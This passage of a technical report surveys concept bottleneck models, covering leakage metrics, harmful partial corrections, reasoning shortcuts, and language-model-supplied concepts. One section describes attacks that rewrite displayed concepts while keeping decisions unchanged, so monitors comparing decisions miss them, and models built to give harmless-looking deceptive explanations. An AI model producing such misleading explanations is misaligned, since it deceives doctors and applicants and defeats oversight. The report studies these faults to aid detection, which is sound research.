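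The trade-off was much worse on another task, adding two handwritten digits. The concepts identify the digit in each image, so they contain all the information needed. But models that combined the concepts linearly could be accurate only if they relied on the side channel. Without it, they were readable but usually wrong. Neural label predictors solved the task from the concepts alone, but their reasoning isn't readable. When Debot and Marra gave a rule-based model rules taken from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate while hardly using its side channel. A better readable rule is therefore worth trying before adding a side channel.

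### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Doctors will rarely check every concept, and correcting only some of them can do harm. Suppose a detector misses a bone spur but overestimates joint narrowing, and the two errors cancel out. A doctor who corrects only the narrowing makes the estimated grade too low. Side channels add another risk. If a detector often misses bone spurs in blurred X-rays, the model may learn to use the side channel to recognise blur and raise the grade to compensate. When a doctor then adds the missing spur, the model counts it twice.

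Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where R(S) is the model's average error after the corrections and R(∅) its error before any. Corrections are harmful if η(S) is above zero. In experiments on artificial and real data, less complete concept lists went together with more harm.

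This finding bears on a dispute about how to train such models. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, the concept representations must carry some extra information for the model to be accurate, and that this information need not interfere with corrections. The proposed safeguard is to penalize the model during training for errors that remain when every concept has been corrected. Verghese and colleagues prove that the extra information can do arbitrarily large harm even when two conditions meant to make it harmless hold almost exactly. They also found that the proposed training reduces harm when every concept is corrected but does not reliably prevent it when only some are. They added a second penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept to its true value increases the error. Together, the two penalties greatly reduced the harm from partial corrections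 and preserved accuracy. The second penalty matters more in a clinic, because a busy doctor is likely to correct only a few concepts.

### Keeping the bottleneck

Other researchers try to improve accuracy without giving the label predictor information beyond the named concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains the label predictor to learn from a black box's outputs while still receiving only concepts as input. This can improve how the predictor uses the concepts, but it can't supply information that the concepts lack.

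De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, change the list of concepts instead. They extract patterns that a black box has already learned, name them with a multimodal language model, and build a CBM from the named concepts. These models were more accurate than earlier CBMs that used equally few concepts per decision. The concepts are useful for prediction because the black box used them, but someone still has to check that the names match the patterns.

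A third approach limits the black box to certain cases. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) uses a small tree of yes-or-no questions about concepts that either answers or passes the case to a black box. On the bird photographs, a tree at most eight questions deep matched a CBM whose label predictor was a neural network with 60,000 parameters. The tree gave a sufficient explanation for 57% of the photographs. This is easier to understand than a side channel that slightly influences every decision, because users know which decisions have a complete explanation from the concepts onward. But the unexplained 43% may include the difficult cases, in which a patient or applicant most needs a reason.

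### Is there one trade-off?

How much accuracy a CBM loses depends on its concept list, although researchers often write as if the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability were fixed. The robot task is good evidence of this, because the pictures and the rule stayed the same while the list changed. Before corrections, the CBM was about 3.5 points behind the black box with one list and 10 points behind with the other. After perfect corrections, it was four points ahead with the first list and two points behind with the second. Espinosa Zarlenga varied the length of the list on the bird photographs and likewise found that accuracy depended on it, most of all for independently trained CBMs. A single reported loss therefore describes one list on one dataset, as with the loss of 0.05 to 0.09 in kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) that *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations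 Help?* (2026) reports for a model of pain in sheep.

Accuracy and interpretability still conflict in many tasks. If experts can't name what distinguishes two kinds of tumour, no readable list of concepts will contain it, and a hospital must give up either some accuracy or part of the explanation. Knab and colleagues add that a longer list can restore accuracy but is harder for a person to inspect.

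Developers can find out which problem they have by training and testing a readable label predictor on the true concept values. If it is less accurate than a black box, the concept list is incomplete or the rule is too simple, and a better detector will not close the gap. If it does well but the full CBM does not, the detector is at fault, and better images or a few expert corrections may help. Both cases occurred with the robots. With the right concepts, using true values raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, so the detector was the main problem. With the concepts found from a sample, using true values raised accuracy only to 85.7%, still below the black box, and the developers would have needed to add "pointy feet" to the list.

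## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

When a developer adds "pointy feet" to a model's list of concepts, the model produces a score with that label, but the score may not measure feet. The concept detector is trained to match human labels and, in joint training, to help predict the outcome. Its score can do both well and still carry information beyond what its name describes, or depend on the wrong part of the picture. People who read such scores as reasons, or correct them, can therefore make mistakes even if the model is accurate.

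### Two kinds of leakage

Leakage is information that a concept's score or representation carries beyond what the concept's name says. The extra information can concern the outcome or the other concepts. Researchers express both with mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cⱼ be the true value of concept j, Ĉⱼ the model's score for it, and Y the outcome. The score leaks information about the outcome if

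I(Ĉⱼ; Y) > I(Cⱼ; Y),

and about another concept k if

I(Ĉⱼ; Cₖ) > I(Cⱼ; Cₖ).

The right-hand sides matter because a useful concept should be informative. Streaks make melanoma more likely, so a streak score may help predict melanoma. The score leaks only if it helps more than knowing whether streaks are actually present would.

Suppose a clinic has 100 photographs of moles, 50 of them melanomas, all too blurred to show whether the mole has streaks. Half the moles in each group have streaks, so their presence gives no information about the diagnosis, and I(C; Y) = 0. Because the photographs don't show streaks, the detector should output 0.5 for each one. Instead, a jointly trained detector outputs 0.51 for every melanoma and 0.49 for every harmless mole, and the label predictor learns a weight of 1,000 and a bias of −500. The sum is then 10 for melanomas and −10 for harmless moles, which gives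 a probability of melanoma above 99.99% or below 0.01%. The streak score now carries one full bit of information about the diagnosis, but a doctor sees a score of about 0.5 for all 100 photographs, with no visible reason for the different diagnoses.

Suppose she examines one of the harmless moles herself, finds streaks, and changes 0.49 to 1. The sum jumps to 500 and the model predicts melanoma with certainty, so her accurate correction produces a wrong diagnosis. The detector could use the same code with 0.99 and 0.97 on moles that all have clear streaks, and its concept accuracy would also be 100%.

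### How researchers found it

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, cut the list of ten knee concepts to one and trained a separate model for each concept. If each model used only its named concept, it should have predicted the arthritis grade about as well as a predictor given that concept's true value. That predictor's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, but the jointly trained CBMs had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. For one concept, the true value gave an error of 0.80 and the CBM 0.44, the same as Koh and colleagues' standard network, which has no bottleneck. That CBM's single concept value therefore carried nearly all the information about the grade that the network had found in the X-ray.

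Models with separately trained detectors stayed much closer to the true-value predictor, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only method that works as intended. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that separate training doesn't prevent leakage either. They took handwritten digits, half odd and half even, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a detector for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer to both is always "no", so the concepts cannot help anyone tell odd from even. A label predictor that received only the two scores was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

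The detector had never seen the odd-or-even labels, so training did not reward it for encoding them. Its scores still carried that information because a probability also reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and some digits look slightly more like a 4 than others do. The "is a 4" score correlated with the main direction in which the images differ (−0.72), and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

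Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task with three independent concepts, in which the outcome was "yes" if at least two were present, and left the third off the concept list. A predictor that knew the true values of the other two reached an AUC of 87.5%, but a jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 99.9%, and each of its scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 75%. They tried some obvious remedies. Adding an unnamed score for the missing concept did not reliably remove this information from the named scores. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

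Rounding every score to "yes" or "no" works better. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this with concepts that were uninformative by design. The label predictor was highly accurate when given probabilities, but its accuracy fell to about 50% with rounded scores, as it should. (Sinha and Zhang's survey attributes the opposite finding to Mahinpei and colleagues, who blame the probabilities.) But rounding doesn't always remove the code. It would turn both 0.99 and 0.97 into "yes", but 0.51 and 0.49 into "yes" and "no", which preserves the difference. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image.

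### Measuring leakage

Ordinary accuracy figures can miss the problem completely. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) trained two CBMs on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, and both got essentially every concept and final answer right. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model stayed perfect, but the other's accuracy dropped to about 33%.

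They propose two scores that follow the inequalities above. The first measures leakage about the outcome:

CTLⱼ = max( 0, [ I(Ĉⱼ; Y) − I(Cⱼ; Y) ] / H(Y) ).

H(Y) is the entropy of the outcome, meaning the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the case. In the mole example H(Y) is one bit, so the streak score has a CTL of 1, the maximum. The second score measures leakage between concepts:

ICLⱼₖ = max( 0, I(Ĉⱼ; Ĉₖ) / √(H(Ĉⱼ)H(Ĉₖ)) − I(Cⱼ; Cₖ) / √(H(Cⱼ)H(Cₖ)) ).

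It measures whether two scores predict each other better than the true concepts predict each other. Averaging each measure over concepts gives one number per model, and the values for individual concepts show which are riskiest to correct.

To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs with many settings and checked whether the leakier ones lost more accuracy when every concept was corrected. The table gives the correlations for these scores and for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score.

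| Data | Leakage about the outcome (CTL) | Leakage between concepts (ICL) | Older measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six artificial datasets | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Parisini and colleagues call their scores "strongly predictive" of behaviour under corrections, which is fair for the artificial data and the birds. On the skin lesions, the only medical data in the test, the correlation is 0.49, so CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. A hospital would still have to test corrections directly. The scores remain useful alongside that test, because good behaviour under corrections does not prove that a model is free of leakage.

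Parisini and colleagues use the scores to identify four causes of leakage. One is a low λ, the weight on concept errors in joint training. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and at values above about 10 the models sometimes failed to learn the task or began to leak more again. Another cause is a concept score that can take more values than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, but a probability can take any value between them and a raw score can be any number. Models with raw scores leaked more. Concept embeddings are vectors, so they can hold even more extra information, and Parisini and colleagues think embeddings may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

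An incomplete concept set also causes leakage. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so training can lead the model to encode signs of spread in its tumour grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade also overwrites that information.

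The last cause of leakage is a label predictor that is too simple, which increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. If the true rule isn't a weighted sum, joint training can distort the concept scores until a weighted sum fits. Making the formula easier to read can therefore make its inputs less trustworthy, and a developer who checks only the formula will not notice.

### Looking at the wrong part of the picture

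Even a concept score that carries no extra information can be based on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues drew heat maps for the bird concepts and found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, while the map for "leg colour" missed the legs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often have similar maps for the same photograph. A user who saw only one of these maps might conclude that the model had used the right part of the photograph. However, heat maps alone are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues concede that existing methods for producing them may not suit CBMs.

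Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacking out parts of each photograph and measuring how far the concept scores moved. Covering the part of the bird that a concept describes moved that concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part moved it by 0.107. When they covered the tail in one photograph, the prediction for "tail colour" stayed the same because, they explain, the detector infers it from the head and body.

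That inference is often correct. If 95% of birds with a brown back also have a brown tail, a detector that looks only at the back will be right about the tails of 95% of those birds. It will be wrong about the other 5%, for which a separate tail score would be useful. In a knee model, a detector could infer bone spurs from a narrowed joint space. A doctor would then see two findings that support severe arthritis, although the model had detected only one. The leakage scores might not reveal this, because they measure how much information a concept score carries, not where in the image it came from.

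Part of the problem is that the bird labels describe the species, not the photograph, so the detector learned from pictures labelled "brown tail" in which the tail may not be visible. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that earlier findings relied on such labels, and that labelling each image separately might give better results. Raman and colleagues' results offer some support for this. On photographs of everyday objects, where the labels do describe each picture, covering an object changed its score by 0.144, and covering another object changed it by 0.095. The gap is wider than for the birds, but the detectors still depended heavily on the surroundings.

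### Right decisions through wrong concepts

Some systems learn concepts without concept labels. People supply the rule that connects the concepts to the decision, and the system learns to detect the concepts from examples labelled only with the correct decision. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analysed a fault of these systems called a reasoning shortcut, in which the decisions are right but the concepts have the wrong meaning.

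*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its detector reports "red light" whenever it sees either one, the car will stop every time it should. But when it stops for a child in the road, its explanation will be a red light, even if there was none.

A car can drive correctly even if its detector gets the concepts wrong. A scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. The car drives correctly as long as the detector reports "neither" for the empty scene and anything else for the other three. Each of those three scenes can produce any of three reports, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 detectors let the car drive correctly, but only one gets the concepts right. More driving data of the same kind would not distinguish them, though in this idealised case one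 labelled picture of each kind of scene would rule out the other 26.

The difference appears when the rule changes. Suppose the car may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are in the way. The faulty detector classifies a pedestrian as a red light, so the car drives on. A formal proof that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is detected would not guarantee that it stops for actual pedestrians.

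*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that in general the correct concepts cannot be identified from final labels alone. Marconato and colleagues review remedies, including training on several tasks at once, and conclude that nobody has yet found an effective one that doesn't need substantial labelling. An ordinary CBM is less exposed to this problem because it learns from concept labels. The risk returns if a developer labels only a few concepts to save money, or sets λ close to zero.

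### Small changes that rewrite the explanation

An explanation can also change while the decision stays the same. In the melanoma example at the start of the report, scores of 0.9 for streaks and 0.2 for the pigment network together contributed 1.75 to the sum. Scores of 0 for streaks and 0.875 for the network contribute the same amount. The estimated probability is 0.38 in both cases, but a doctor would read in the first case that the mole has streaks and in the second that it has an irregular network.

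Sinha and Zhang describe research from 2023 that deliberately produced such switches by adding small disturbances to an image. The attacks erased a concept, introduced one that was absent, or did both at once. Unlike the usual attack on an image classifier, they left the predicted label unchanged, so a monitoring system that compares only decisions would not detect them.

Raman and colleagues found a related weakness, that a detector can work well on normal images and still be easy to manipulate. They used artificial pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others, and all their detectors identified the shapes perfectly. Yet changing only pixels outside a shape's own position could move its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in detectors with seven layers. The altered images were very unlike the training pictures. Between ordinary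 pictures with the same shape in one position and different shapes elsewhere, the score for that shape moved by only 0.06, provided that training had covered at least half of the possible combinations.

In a hospital with no adversary, bad labels are probably a bigger worry than deliberate attacks. In lending or insurance, a company may have a motive to conceal the reasons for its decisions. It could make the displayed concepts look harmless without changing any decision, much as Slack and colleagues' deceptive models produced harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

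### Sheep in pain

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (September 2026) shows how an average can hide a concept that a model has barely learned. The study grades pain in sheep from photographs of their faces, using a clinical scale that describes the ears, eyes and nose. Only 24 of its 484 graded images show severe pain. The CBM scores eight states, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed", and predicts one of three pain grades from a weighted sum of those scores. Its chance-corrected agreement with the annotated grades (κ) was 0.524, compared with 0.609 for a similar network without concepts. The results varied enough between test runs that the true gap could be smaller or larger.

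Concept accuracy was 80.1% over all 1,941 annotated ears, eyes and noses. A model that always named the most common state for each part of the face would score higher, at 86.9%.

| State | Cases | Share of that body part | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear flat (no pain) | 762 | 87.0% | 97.5% |
| Ear rotated | 80 | 9.1% | 52.5% |
| Ear flipped | 34 | 3.9% | 32.4% |
| Eye open (no pain) | 629 | 85.8% | 97.5% |
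| Eye partly closed | 104 | 14.2% | 58.7% |
| Nose, shallow U (no pain) | 296 | 89.2% | 24.3% |
| Nose, shallow V | 35 | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| Nose, extended V | 1 | 0.3% | 0% |

These figures imply that the model classified 91% of the ears and eyes correctly, but only about 26% of the noses. The pooled 80% therefore understates the accuracy of the ear and eye detectors and obscures the failure of the nose detector, which misread three in four relaxed noses. The ear and eye detectors found a good share of the rare signs of pain, which a constant guess would always miss. They misread only 2.5% of flat ears and open eyes, so they did not find those signs by predicting them everywhere.

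An extended V in the nose is the scale's sign of severe pain, and it occurs once in the data. In twelve images examined more closely, the model assigned it to six of the eleven noses, all of them in fact relaxed, and each time it counted as evidence that the sheep was not in pain. The detector was responding to some visual cue that goes along with healthy sheep, and the label predictor gave that cue a sensible weight, but the concept's name did not describe the cue.

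Before building the CBM, the researchers had tried a model that compared each part of the face with written clinical descriptions. It produced charts of the descriptions it had supposedly used, and sentences about them. But deleting a description changed the output by only about 0.0001, so the sentences did not explain the decision. The CBM avoids this problem because its decision depends only on its eight concept scores. However, when the researchers trained the same CBM without the concept labels, its agreement on pain stayed at 0.528 while its concept accuracy fell from 80.1% to 10.9%. A bottleneck therefore ensures that a model uses its named scores, but establishing that the names are right requires concept labels and a separate test of each concept.

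### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field has drawn the wrong conclusion from findings like these. In this view, developers should try to control leakage rather than eliminate it, because a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs some leakage to be accurate. Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, write that if nobody can supply the missing concepts, the task does not suit a concept-based model.

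The defence depends on a distinction between harmful and "benign" leakage. Split a model's representation of the concepts into the part that a correction overwrites and a remainder, R. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The remainder must contain what the concepts leave out about the outcome:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The part that a correction overwrites must also contain the concept's own information about the outcome. The code of 0.51 and 0.49 fails this test because the hidden information is in the number the doctor changes. A separate number for the mole's colour would pass because correcting the streaks doesn't change it.

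To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the training penalty for errors that remain after full correction:

E[ L_Y( f( g(x | C := c) ), y ) ].

Here g(x | C := c) is the detector's output after all the corrections. The penalty directly promotes the first condition. The second is harder to train for, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

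The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model, trained with the penalty, used the 22 concept scores plus a very large side channel of 500 unnamed numbers. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and it responded better to corrections. Its concept scores were almost as good (an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%). For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two independently trained CBMs share (4.5). Without the penalty, the average was only 2.0.

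This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but weaker evidence that the explanations are as good as before. Comparing the top five weights does not show how much the 500 unnamed numbers contribute together, and many small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The unnamed numbers must matter a great deal, because an accuracy gap of 26 points means that on at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model was right where the model limited to named concepts was wrong. The 22 concepts are at best part of the reason the leaky model identified those birds correctly. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would also explain only part of the task, with far lower accuracy.

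Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts two safety concerns as legitimate. Leakage can make corrections much less effective when new cases differ from the training data, and it can help a model exploit accidental patterns, which may affect fairness and privacy. Espinosa Zarlenga does not try to rebut these concerns, arguing that accidental patterns are a problem for neural networks in general.

That is true, but one of the main reasons a hospital would choose a CBM is to catch accidental patterns, such as the word "portable" on a chest X-ray. If the model picks up that word through an unnamed number, the list of concepts will look normal and the doctor will have no more protection than with a black box. She may have less if the list makes her more confident. Benign leakage is defined by its effects on accuracy and corrections, and a model could meet both conditions while relying on "portable" for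 a large share of its decisions. Verghese and colleagues found that the penalty does not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections.

The defence is convincing for identifying birds, because the gain in accuracy is large and a mistake does little harm. It is much less convincing for a lender that owes applicants an explanation of the procedure it actually used. A developer who allows leakage should at least report how often the unnamed information changes the decision, which Debot and Marra's score measures.

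### Reading an explanation with these faults in mind

If the label predictor is only a weighted sum of concept scores, the displayed contributions show exactly how it calculates its output. The reader can use them to work out what the model would predict with different scores. This does not hold for models with a side channel or concept embeddings.

A concept's large contribution to a prediction is also poor evidence that the concept is related to the disease. In an example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a model's predicted probability of "increased tremors" is a strong sign of Parkinson's disease. Tremors and Parkinson's may still not go together in the data, because the score may contain other information that predicts the disease. A researcher would need to check the tremor labels to find out.

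Explanations are more useful for rejecting a decision than for confirming one. If the screen shows "streaks: 0.9" and the doctor sees streaks, the model may still have got the number from the colour of the mole. If she sees none, she has found a real error, whatever its cause, and has a reason to distrust the result. The sheep model graded one healthy animal correctly but classified its nose as the tense, extended V of severe pain. That image counts as a success in the κ of 0.524. A farmer who knew the scale and looked at the sheep would have seen that something was wrong with the nose detector.

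## Can language models supply the concepts and the arguments?

To avoid having people label concepts by hand, researchers have used language models to list the concepts and other models to find them in each image. In newer systems, a language model writes the arguments for and against a decision, or it answers questions about a case and a simple rule combines the answers. This saves labour but adds another opaque model whose output somebody has to check.

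### A bottleneck without concept labels

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, set the pattern for much of this work. Their method has four steps.

First, the language model GPT-3 answers three requests for each class. For "lemon", it lists the features that matter most for recognising one, the things usually seen around one, and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deletes phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and phrases that match none of the training images well. It also deletes phrases too close to the name of a class, since "it looks like a lemon" would not explain why an image was classified as a lemon.

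Second, CLIP scores every remaining phrase against every training image. CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors (E_I) and another that does the same for text (E_T). The score of image i for phrase j is the product of the two vectors:

Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ) · E_T(tⱼ).

Third, the method trains a new layer on top of an existing image network to produce scores that rise and fall with CLIP's. It drops any concept whose scores the layer can't reproduce well on held-out images. Fourth, it trains a linear rule to predict the class from these scores, with a penalty that leaves 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

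The resulting model identified 74.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for a standard network. It was also the first CBM for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where it scored 72.0% and the standard network 76.1%. The method needed no human concept labels, but nobody checked the concepts either, and the detector for "yellow legs" learns to detect whatever raises CLIP's score for that phrase.

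### Do the machine's labels agree with people's?

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They kept the concept lists that came with three datasets and replaced only the human labels, so a badly chosen list can't explain their results. The table gives precision and recall in per cent, averaged over concepts. Low precision means the machine's labels include many concepts that people did not see, and low recall means they leave out many that people did see.

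| Images | Concepts | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated shapes | 42 | 32 / 30 | 18 / 64 | 13 / 13 |
| Celebrity faces | 39 | 58 / 65 | 56 / 54 | 69 / 67 |
| Birds | 112 | 53 / 58 | 97 / 90 | 92 / 66 |

The labels were worst for the shapes, although their concepts are simple colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike the photographs the models had learned from. If so, the models could also label medical scans poorly.

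The labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, closely match the human labels on the bird images, but this agreement may overstate how well it detects concepts. According to De Santis and colleagues, developers using the usual method built on this detector assign each concept to certain classes and look for it only in pictures of those classes. The human bird labels are also assigned by species, so the class assignments alone could produce much of the agreement.

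The bad labels did not show in the models' final accuracy. On the faces, where the task was to tell men from women, three designs that used machine labels had F1 scores between 0.97 and 0.99 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while an ordinary CBM with human labels scored 0.95. On the shapes, Oikarinen's design reached 0.96 even though fewer than a third of CLIP's labels were right by this measure.

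These were small models, and newer ones probably label better. A developer can check by having people label a few hundred cases and comparing their labels with the language model's. This check is worth doing before anyone relies on corrections, because Skirzyński and colleagues found that correcting machine-labelled concepts could make a model less accurate.

The list of concepts can also be wrong. For photographs of skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts. A detector trained on such a phrase still gives every photograph a score, and the label predictor can use that score.

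### Would random words do as well?

A model with enough concepts can sometimes match a black box regardless of what the concepts are called. A standard network describes each image with a fixed number of values in its last layer (2,048 in the one used for ImageNet), and each concept score is a weighted sum of those values. With at least 2,048 different sums, a linear rule can normally recover the original values and reproduce the black box's predictions. Studies that De Santis and colleagues cite found that about half as many concepts as values can be enough. Oikarinen's ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts, and only its sparse final rule limited this effect.

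De Santis and colleagues therefore compare models that use the same small number of concepts per decision. They count the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the melanoma example, the contributions were 1.35, 0.40 and 0.25, for a total of 2.00. The two largest cover only 87.5%, so the count is three.

They then replaced the concepts in an existing method with random words. On the birds, that model came close to the black box's accuracy while using only one or two words per decision. The method had assigned each word to particular species and marked it as present only in their pictures, so the detector for a random word had learned to recognise those species. When the researchers labelled every concept across all species, accuracy fell sharply for both real and random words.

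In their own method, real concepts outperformed random words when each decision used three to five terms, but the two performed about equally well at ten or more. A long explanation from a label-free model is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts account for the model's accuracy. Developers who report accuracy should also report the accuracy achieved with random words.

### Taking the concepts from a trained network

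Instead of guessing which concepts might be useful, De Santis and colleagues, at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, start from a black box that already performs the task. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the black box's internal values a as a longer list h, most of which is zero, and then reconstructs a from h. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where â is the reconstruction. The first term preserves the information. The second penalises non-zero entries, which encourages each entry to respond to one recognisable pattern.

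The language model GPT-4.1 names each entry by writing a short description based on ten images that activate the entry strongly and ten that don't. The researchers treat this name as a guess, so they also have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images for each concept and train a new detector on those labels. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $12 for the 73 skin concepts.

The table shows accuracy in per cent when about five concepts account for each decision.

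| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The gain over the older method is large, which shows that the older method's 74.3% on the birds depended heavily on using many concepts at once. The gap to the black box is widest on the skin lesions, the only medical task, where the concept detectors were also weakest. Measured against GPT-4.1's labels, the detectors had an average AUC of 80.6%, and the worst tenth averaged 67.0%. The comparison used no dermatologists' labels, so even a high AUC would show only that the detectors agree with GPT-4.1.

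Explanations can help users find and correct a model's errors. For one skin lesion, the model wrongly predicted a basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that were not there. Setting that concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct diagnosis.

In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the concepts a task needs. They too begin with a black box (the "teacher") and a large pool of patterns from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, their method finds the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, looks for regions that influenced the teacher but not the bottleneck, and adds the pattern that best explains the remaining difference. The final model can stop after any number of concepts. It needed two to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult picture of a polar bear.

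On six image datasets, the bottleneck reached or came close to the teacher's accuracy, and was within two points of it on the skin lesions. On five of the datasets, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear rule over the autoencoder's full list. The exception was the skin lesions, where the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. A dermatologist could check a few dozen concept names in an afternoon, but several hundred would take much longer.

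Stammer and colleagues warn that their method selects concepts by how well they match the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If a chest X-ray network relies on the word "portable", a faithful bottleneck will rely on it too. That could be useful, because the shortcut would then appear in a list that someone can read and edit. But that person will notice the shortcut only if the concept's name reveals it, and a naming model might call the same pattern "bright marks near the edge".

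In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) propose ways to judge such concepts when no human labels exist. One test measures how similar the image regions behind a concept look to one another. Concepts from sparse autoencoders did comparatively well on it. However, a concept with the wrong name can still pass if it is wrong in the same way every time.

### Language models with a concept layer

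*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text by putting a layer of named concepts inside a language model. When the model classifies text, its decision depends only on those concepts, as in an ordinary CBM. When it writes, the next word also depends on unnamed numbers, because no list of concepts could cover everything a sentence might need. These numbers are a side channel, which the researchers train to carry as little information about the named concepts as possible.

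In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a language model's concepts can correct its medical mistakes. They used Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has a layer of 33,732 medical concepts. The task was triage, or deciding which patients need urgent help. A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those described a hazard such as an overdose or a severe allergic reaction. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, and 12 of those described hazards. Three physicians decided the right answers.

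Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards. The researchers then picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard and set them to various levels. On the physician-written cases, the best setting, oddly, was to switch these concepts off. This corrected 17 of the 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of the 47 that the model had caught, leaving it with 39. Switching off random concepts instead corrected 26 and lost 29, so the choice of concepts made no detectable difference.

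The concept layer had almost no influence on the output. Almost all of its scores (99.92%) were below 0.01, and Basu and colleagues suggest that the model sends information by other routes. This is good evidence that a concept layer gives people no control if the model can bypass it. It is much weaker evidence against an ordinary CBM, where changing a score must change the sum. Steerling-8B was also very bad at the task before any corrections. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so corrections had little skill to bring out.

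The study also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with no concept layer. It detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), but a linear classifier trained on its internal activity separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. The researchers describe the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents and what it does.

That gap is probably overstated, for three reasons. First, it subtracts a detection rate from an AUC, which is a different quantity. Second, the program that read Qwen's answers searched for urgent words and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider"; an improved version raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%. Third, most hazards were in the physician-written half of the cases and most harmless cases were in the half made up of real messages, so a classifier that recognised only which half a case came from would have an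 AUC of about 83%.

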